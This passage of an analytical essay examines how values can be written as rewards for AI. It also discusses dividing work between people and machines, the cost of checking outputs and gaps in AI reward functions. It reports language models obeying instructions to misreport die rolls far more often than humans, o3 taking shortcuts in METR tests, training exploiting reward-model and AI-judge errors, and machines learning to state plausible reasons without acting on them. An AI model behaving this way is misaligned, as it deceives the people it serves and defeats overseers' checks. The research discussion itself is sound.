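- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
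- Many values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held.
- Powerful machines change the world in ways that make the original statement of values out of date.

For example, developers might train a machine to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. If it later learns to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either that its explanations are clear or that they are accurate. The developers never said which they wanted because they had not needed to distinguish the two.

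According to Spizzirri, each problem blocks the remedy for another. Learning values from data works only if the data agree, which they won't if values conflict. Weighing conflicting values requires moral grounds that the data cannot supply. And both remedies assume that the concepts stay fixed. On this view, regular updates don't solve the problem, because every new version has the same defects.

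The argument sets too high a standard for a statement of values. Laws are also incomplete and go out of date, but they can still work well if courts and legislatures keep repairing them. Children receive examples and instructions from which no moral conclusion strictly follows, and many still grow up decent. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments also count against a strict version of the trap, since training Claude to give ethical advice improved its behaviour in situations unlike those in the training examples. Spizzirri accepts that such methods are useful and claims only that there is a limit to what they can achieve. Experiments on today's models cannot rule out such a limit for much more capable ones.

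### A utility function for any ethical view

Defenders of reward functions can answer many of these objections convincingly by describing outcomes in more detail. An objective that scores only outcomes, the kind that Marklund and colleagues study, gives rent collected by deceiving a tenant the same value as rent collected honestly. But a designer can treat "rent collected by deception" as a different outcome and give it a low value. As Neth notes, a utility function can include fairness and justice in this way, and so represent many ethical theories. The designer could also include earlier decisions in the description of an outcome, which would account for equal treatment. A single function still could not represent options on a par, because it ranks every pair.

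Any behaviour, even a cruel one, maximises some function, such as the one that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Knowing that a suitable function exists therefore does not help a designer find it. Neth thinks the true function is presumably too complicated for anyone to write down. If the housing office recorded twenty yes-or-no facts about each tenant, there would be about a million kinds of case. To say which cases deserve the same answer, the office would have to consider about 550 billion pairs.

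The theorems about memoryless rewards therefore matter less in practice than their names suggest. A designer can usually avoid the limits they describe by adding memory or a second number. It is harder to find out whether the machine is satisfying the value, or to say beforehand what that would involve. A designer who uses a proxy because of these difficulties faces the danger that Neth's balance conditions describe.

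### Sorting values by the obstacle

None of the authors above sorts values by the four kinds of obstacle. The classification in the table is original and open to dispute.

| Kind of value | Main obstacle | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and fairness of treatment | Memory-dependent | A record of earlier cases |
| Rights and prohibitions | Inexpressible by one number, if absolute | A second reward with strict priority, or removing the option |
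| Acting for the right reason | Unobservable | Tests that change only the irrelevant facts |
| Incomparable goods | Inexpressible by one number | Several scoring functions, and a person to choose when they disagree |
| Contested or still-forming values | Unstatable | Case-by-case judgement and rules that people can revise |

Fairness of treatment can be hard to write as a reward for more than one reason. If it means that two groups of tenants should have the same approval rate, a running count for each group is enough. If it means treating like cases alike, someone must also decide which cases are alike, and the criteria for that often can't be stated. People in an office might agree that a tenant's surname is irrelevant but disagree about whether a history of late payment is.

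Rights are easiest to protect when they forbid a specific act. The office does not have to weigh unlawful eviction against other outcomes if its software cannot issue eviction notices. A right not to be exposed to a risk is harder to protect, because the office has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the right is then no longer absolute.

A machine's reasons are only partly observable. If one machine refuses a tenant for lack of evidence and another refuses because of the tenant's surname, any reward based on their decisions is the same for both. Repeating the case with a different surname would expose the second machine. But nobody can repeat every case, and rewarding the machine for the reasons it gives may only teach it to state better reasons. METR sees the same danger in punishing whatever a monitor detects. Spizzirri would add that a machine could pass every such test and still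 only imitate someone who responds to reasons. For the tenants, this matters mainly if the imitation fails in a case that nobody tested.

For contested values, Silver and colleagues suggest human feedback, which can provide a reward for "I'll know it when I see it" goals. This works as long as a person is judging. A reward model trained on those judgements turns them into a fixed rule, which may become outdated when public opinion changes. The Pakistani schools that based raises on the head teacher's judgement avoided this problem, but they depended on the head judging well.

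## Dividing work between people and machines

Most remedies for the multi-task problem protect unmeasured work by weakening the reward for measured work. If the principal can split the job, however, one agent can have a strong reward for the measured work while another does the unmeasured work on a fixed wage. A housing office can split its work by having a machine send rent reminders and a person deal with tenants' excuses for paying late.

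### Sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure

Holmström and Milgrom consider a principal with many small tasks and two identical workers. The tasks are perfect substitutes, so a worker will drop any task that pays less per hour than the rest of the job. The principal therefore has to pay the same rate for every task in a job. If some of those tasks are hard to measure, a high rate carries a large risk cost.

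Suppose a school needs 12 hours of easily measured work and 8 hours of badly measured work. Working t hours costs a person t²/2 dollars, so the tenth hour costs about 10 dollars, and the school must offer a bonus of 10 dollars per hour's worth of results to get someone to work that hour. Each hour of badly measured work also adds a risk cost of 0.05 times the square of the bonus.

| Arrangement | Hours | Bonus | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total cost |
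|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers do some of each | 10 and 10 | $10 and $10 | $100 | $40.00 | $140.00 |
| One does the easily measured work, the other the rest | 12 and 8 | $12 and $8 | $104 | $25.60 | $129.60 |

The uneven workload costs 4 dollars more in effort but saves 14.40 dollars in risk. Holmström and Milgrom prove that, unless all the tasks are equally easy to measure, the best arrangement in their model always gives one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure, a lighter workload and weaker bonuses, even though the two workers start out identical. They also prove that two workers should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear its risk.

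The case for splitting is even stronger when nobody can measure the second kind of work at all, because any bonus in a mixed job would draw the worker away from the unmeasured part, as with the home contractor.

Suppose the school gives the easily measured work, arithmetic drill and marking, to software, and the teacher keeps the discussions and essay writing. A machine needs no compensation for an uncertain income, so noise in the test scores is a much weaker reason to limit how strongly its reward depends on them. The teacher, on a fixed wage, loses no pay by spending an hour on discussion. But the school has to stop judging the teacher by arithmetic scores, or the teacher will go back to using some of the discussion time for drill.

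In the job-design model, the measures are noisy but not distorted, so a strong reward does no harm within the measured job. Arithmetic tests are distorted measures, however, and software trained hard on them may end up teaching the format of the test. Tasks that competed for the teacher's time also now compete for the pupils' time. If scores rise with every extra hour of practice, training will favour whatever keeps pupils practising, which takes time from the teacher's lessons. The school can address both problems by fixing the software's hours in the timetable, much as a firm bans personal errands for a salaried clerk, and by occasionally giving an arithmetic test in a different format.

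### Jobs that do not divide

Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can group tasks. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, so an employer can't make one person responsible for speed and another for care. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car. A designer can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward letting other drivers merge. The same car has to do both, so the designer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly instead of separating the tasks.

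Splitting can also backfire when the tasks are complements. Suppose a teacher spends five hours a week marking and another five planning discussions, and planning takes only five because the marking shows the teacher which pupils misunderstood what. If the teacher doesn't do the marking, planning takes nine. Software that does the marking then saves the teacher one hour instead of five. A good summary of the pupils' mistakes might recover some of the other four hours.

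If two subjects are linked only because learning each helps the pupil learn the other, that does not prevent a machine from teaching one and a person the other.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so firms that automate junior jobs also stop producing the people who could later check the machines. They call this the "missing junior loop". For example, a trainee teacher who never marks a page of sums may not learn to recognise common mistakes. The argument is a prediction, and they also expect practice on simulated cases to speed up learning, which might make up for some of the lost experience.

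### Who has the last word

A person and a machine may both make recommendations on the same decision, such as which pupils need extra help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1997 economic model in which Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to learn about the options. A principal can therefore gain by staying uninformed, because this makes a promise not to interfere believable.

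Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, the machine's choices match the principal's wishes better than the human agent's do, but the human can make an effort to learn more. Suppose the software's choice of pupils is worth 6 to the school on average, while a teacher's is worth 8 if she looks into each case and 4 if she doesn't. If the software decides, the teacher has no reason to investigate, and the school gets 6. If the teacher decides, and cares enough about the outcome to investigate, the school gets 8.

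Better software can then leave the school worse off. If its advice improves to 7, the teacher may accept it without investigating, and the school gets 7 instead of 8. Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a principal who wants the human's effort is more likely to leave the decision with the human, to invest less in the machine's reliability and even to adopt a machine that may be biased. The doctors who hardly corrected the hospital's biased health score may have relied on it in this way, though they may also just have been busy. Once the software does better than a teacher who has investigated, the school has little reason to preserve the teacher's effort.

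### The cost of checking

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called the *verifier's law*, that the easier it is to check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training requires scoring a huge number of attempts, so it works best when checking is objective, quick and cheap. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, while an essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write.

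Wei's law is about what developers can train machines to do, whereas Catalini and colleagues ask what people can safely use. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost to a person of verifying the result. The table gives their names for the four combinations of high and low costs, with examples from a school.

| | A person can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
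| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (marking sums) | Runaway risk zone (planning a pupil's next five years of study) |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone (directing the school play) | Pure tacit zone (winning a shy pupil's trust) |

They worry most about work that is cheap to automate and expensive to check, because firms may profit from using the machine's output unchecked. Suppose a machine drafts a contract for a dollar, with a 5 per cent chance of an error that would cost 1,000 dollars. The expected loss is 50 dollars, so it is worth paying a lawyer 40 dollars to check the draft if the lawyer catches every error. But if four fifths of the loss would fall on other people, the firm expects to lose only 10 dollars and will skip the check.

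Having another AI check the draft would cost only pennies. If the checker misses a tenth of errors at random, the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But if half the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, the rate falls only to 2.75 per cent. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence.

They also argue that the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check will inevitably widen, because computing gets cheaper and human time doesn't. That seems too pessimistic for some fields. A program that checks a formal mathematical proof applies fixed rules of logic, so it isn't prone to the same errors as the model that wrote the proof, and checking a longer proof takes hardly any more of a person's time. In other fields, people can check a random sample, which catches common errors but is likely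 to miss rare, disastrous ones.

A school should hand over to machines the parts of a teacher's job whose results it has the resources to audit. Many tasks that produce a convenient number do not qualify. For example, the minutes that pupils spend on a learning app are very easy to measure but are a poor guide to what they learn.

### Does AI improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that AI progress has sped up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and computers can check answers in them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

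Evaluators at METR measure AI progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

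METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

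Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they remain weaker on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI for METR, its staff found none of them clearly useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

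Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over, but concedes that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

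Wei's law looks right about where AI is strongest, and the evidence doesn't support the idea that progress elsewhere has stalled. How fast AI is improving elsewhere is much less certain, because anyone measuring progress on a hard-to-check task has to score it somehow and will probably end up measuring the part that is easiest to score. A school that reserves discussion for teachers because machines are bad at it may have to reconsider in two years, but the difficulty of telling a good discussion from a plausible one will remain a reason for longer.

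### What people ask machines to do

Delegation can also change how the person delegating behaves. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people report the roll of a die and earn more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each roll, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

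About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. That fell to about three quarters when they had to write explicit rules, and to at most 16 per cent when they only set a goal. The rate for those who chose examples was between these last two. A person who cheats by rule has to write, for example, that a 2 should be reported as a 6. Setting a goal lets them get much the same result by turning a dial toward profit, without spelling out the lie.

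In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to human agents or to language models. They did not consistently ask the machines to cheat more, but the machines complied with such requests far more often. In the die game, human agents followed instructions to cheat outright about 42 per cent of the time, and a language model did so about 93 per cent of the time. A tax-evasion game showed a similar pattern. An explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating reduced compliance more than a general reminder about ethics, but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones, and the stakes were small.

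An employee who refuses to falsify a report protects people outside the firm, but is not paid by contract to do so. Replacing the employee with an obedient machine removes that protection, even if the machine does the measured work perfectly. Requiring managers to write explicit rules might restore some honesty, but the rules will not cover every situation.

### How law and custom complete a contract

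Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Neither lawyers nor designers can foresee every situation, and at some point adding more detail takes too much effort. A designer can't use a reward that no known method can train a machine to follow, just as a contract can't depend on facts that no court could verify. Lawyers and designers may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the terms when they know more or to let a third party settle hard cases. Incomplete rewards are therefore routine and largely unavoidable, even with better engineering.

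Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it. The written agreement is only part of a human contract, because courts and customs supply *implied terms*. Someone who breaks the vase may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it.

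A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, or for disturbing anything, but the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people, in which case they may care very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict whether the people around them would condemn an action, and count that against the action when choosing what to do, rather than machines with one community's values built in. This differs from learning an individual's preferences, because norms belong to a group.

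They also borrow an idea from the economics of ownership. A principal can sometimes solve an incentive problem by selling the firm to the agent, who then cares about everything that affects its value. The equivalent for a system that tags photographs on a social network would be to reward it for the network's growth, advertising revenue and lack of bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. An offensive tag would hurt several of these at once. But growth and revenue are proxies too, and the audits of social media give reason to be cautious about rewarding them.

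Their main proposal is a research programme, presented without experiments. Half of it now looks much easier than in 2018, because a current language model can usually work out that people would mind if the vase were broken. Getting the model to act on that knowledge is harder, as the shortcuts o3 took in METR's tests showed.

### When the judge becomes the proxy

Developers already use something like implied terms. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, and developers often have people or AI judges score answers that can't be checked automatically. A judge can consider things nobody listed in advance, as the Pakistani head teachers did when they decided raises.

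The objection is that training then aims at the judge's approval. If the judge prefers confident answers or overlooks a certain kind of mistake, training will make those answers or mistakes more common, just as it exploited the errors in OpenAI's reward models. Written principles don't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide whether an answer follows them, and that decision becomes the score.

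Several differences may explain why courts, which fill gaps in contracts, are gamed less than the judges that score a model's answers in training. A builder might appear before a judge once or twice in a career, and can't test a thousand versions of an excuse to find one that works. The other side has a lawyer who looks for flaws, and a higher court can overturn the verdict. A model in training may face the same judge millions of times, with nobody arguing the other side. Developers could imitate some of the courts' protections, for instance by changing judges, rewarding a second system for finding faults in the answers, or letting people appeal.

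People who delegate work to machines also need some judgements that never affect the machine's reward. If a school's software coached pupils on essays and was rewarded according to an AI marker's scores, a teacher could mark a few dozen randomly chosen essays each term and keep those marks out of the training data.
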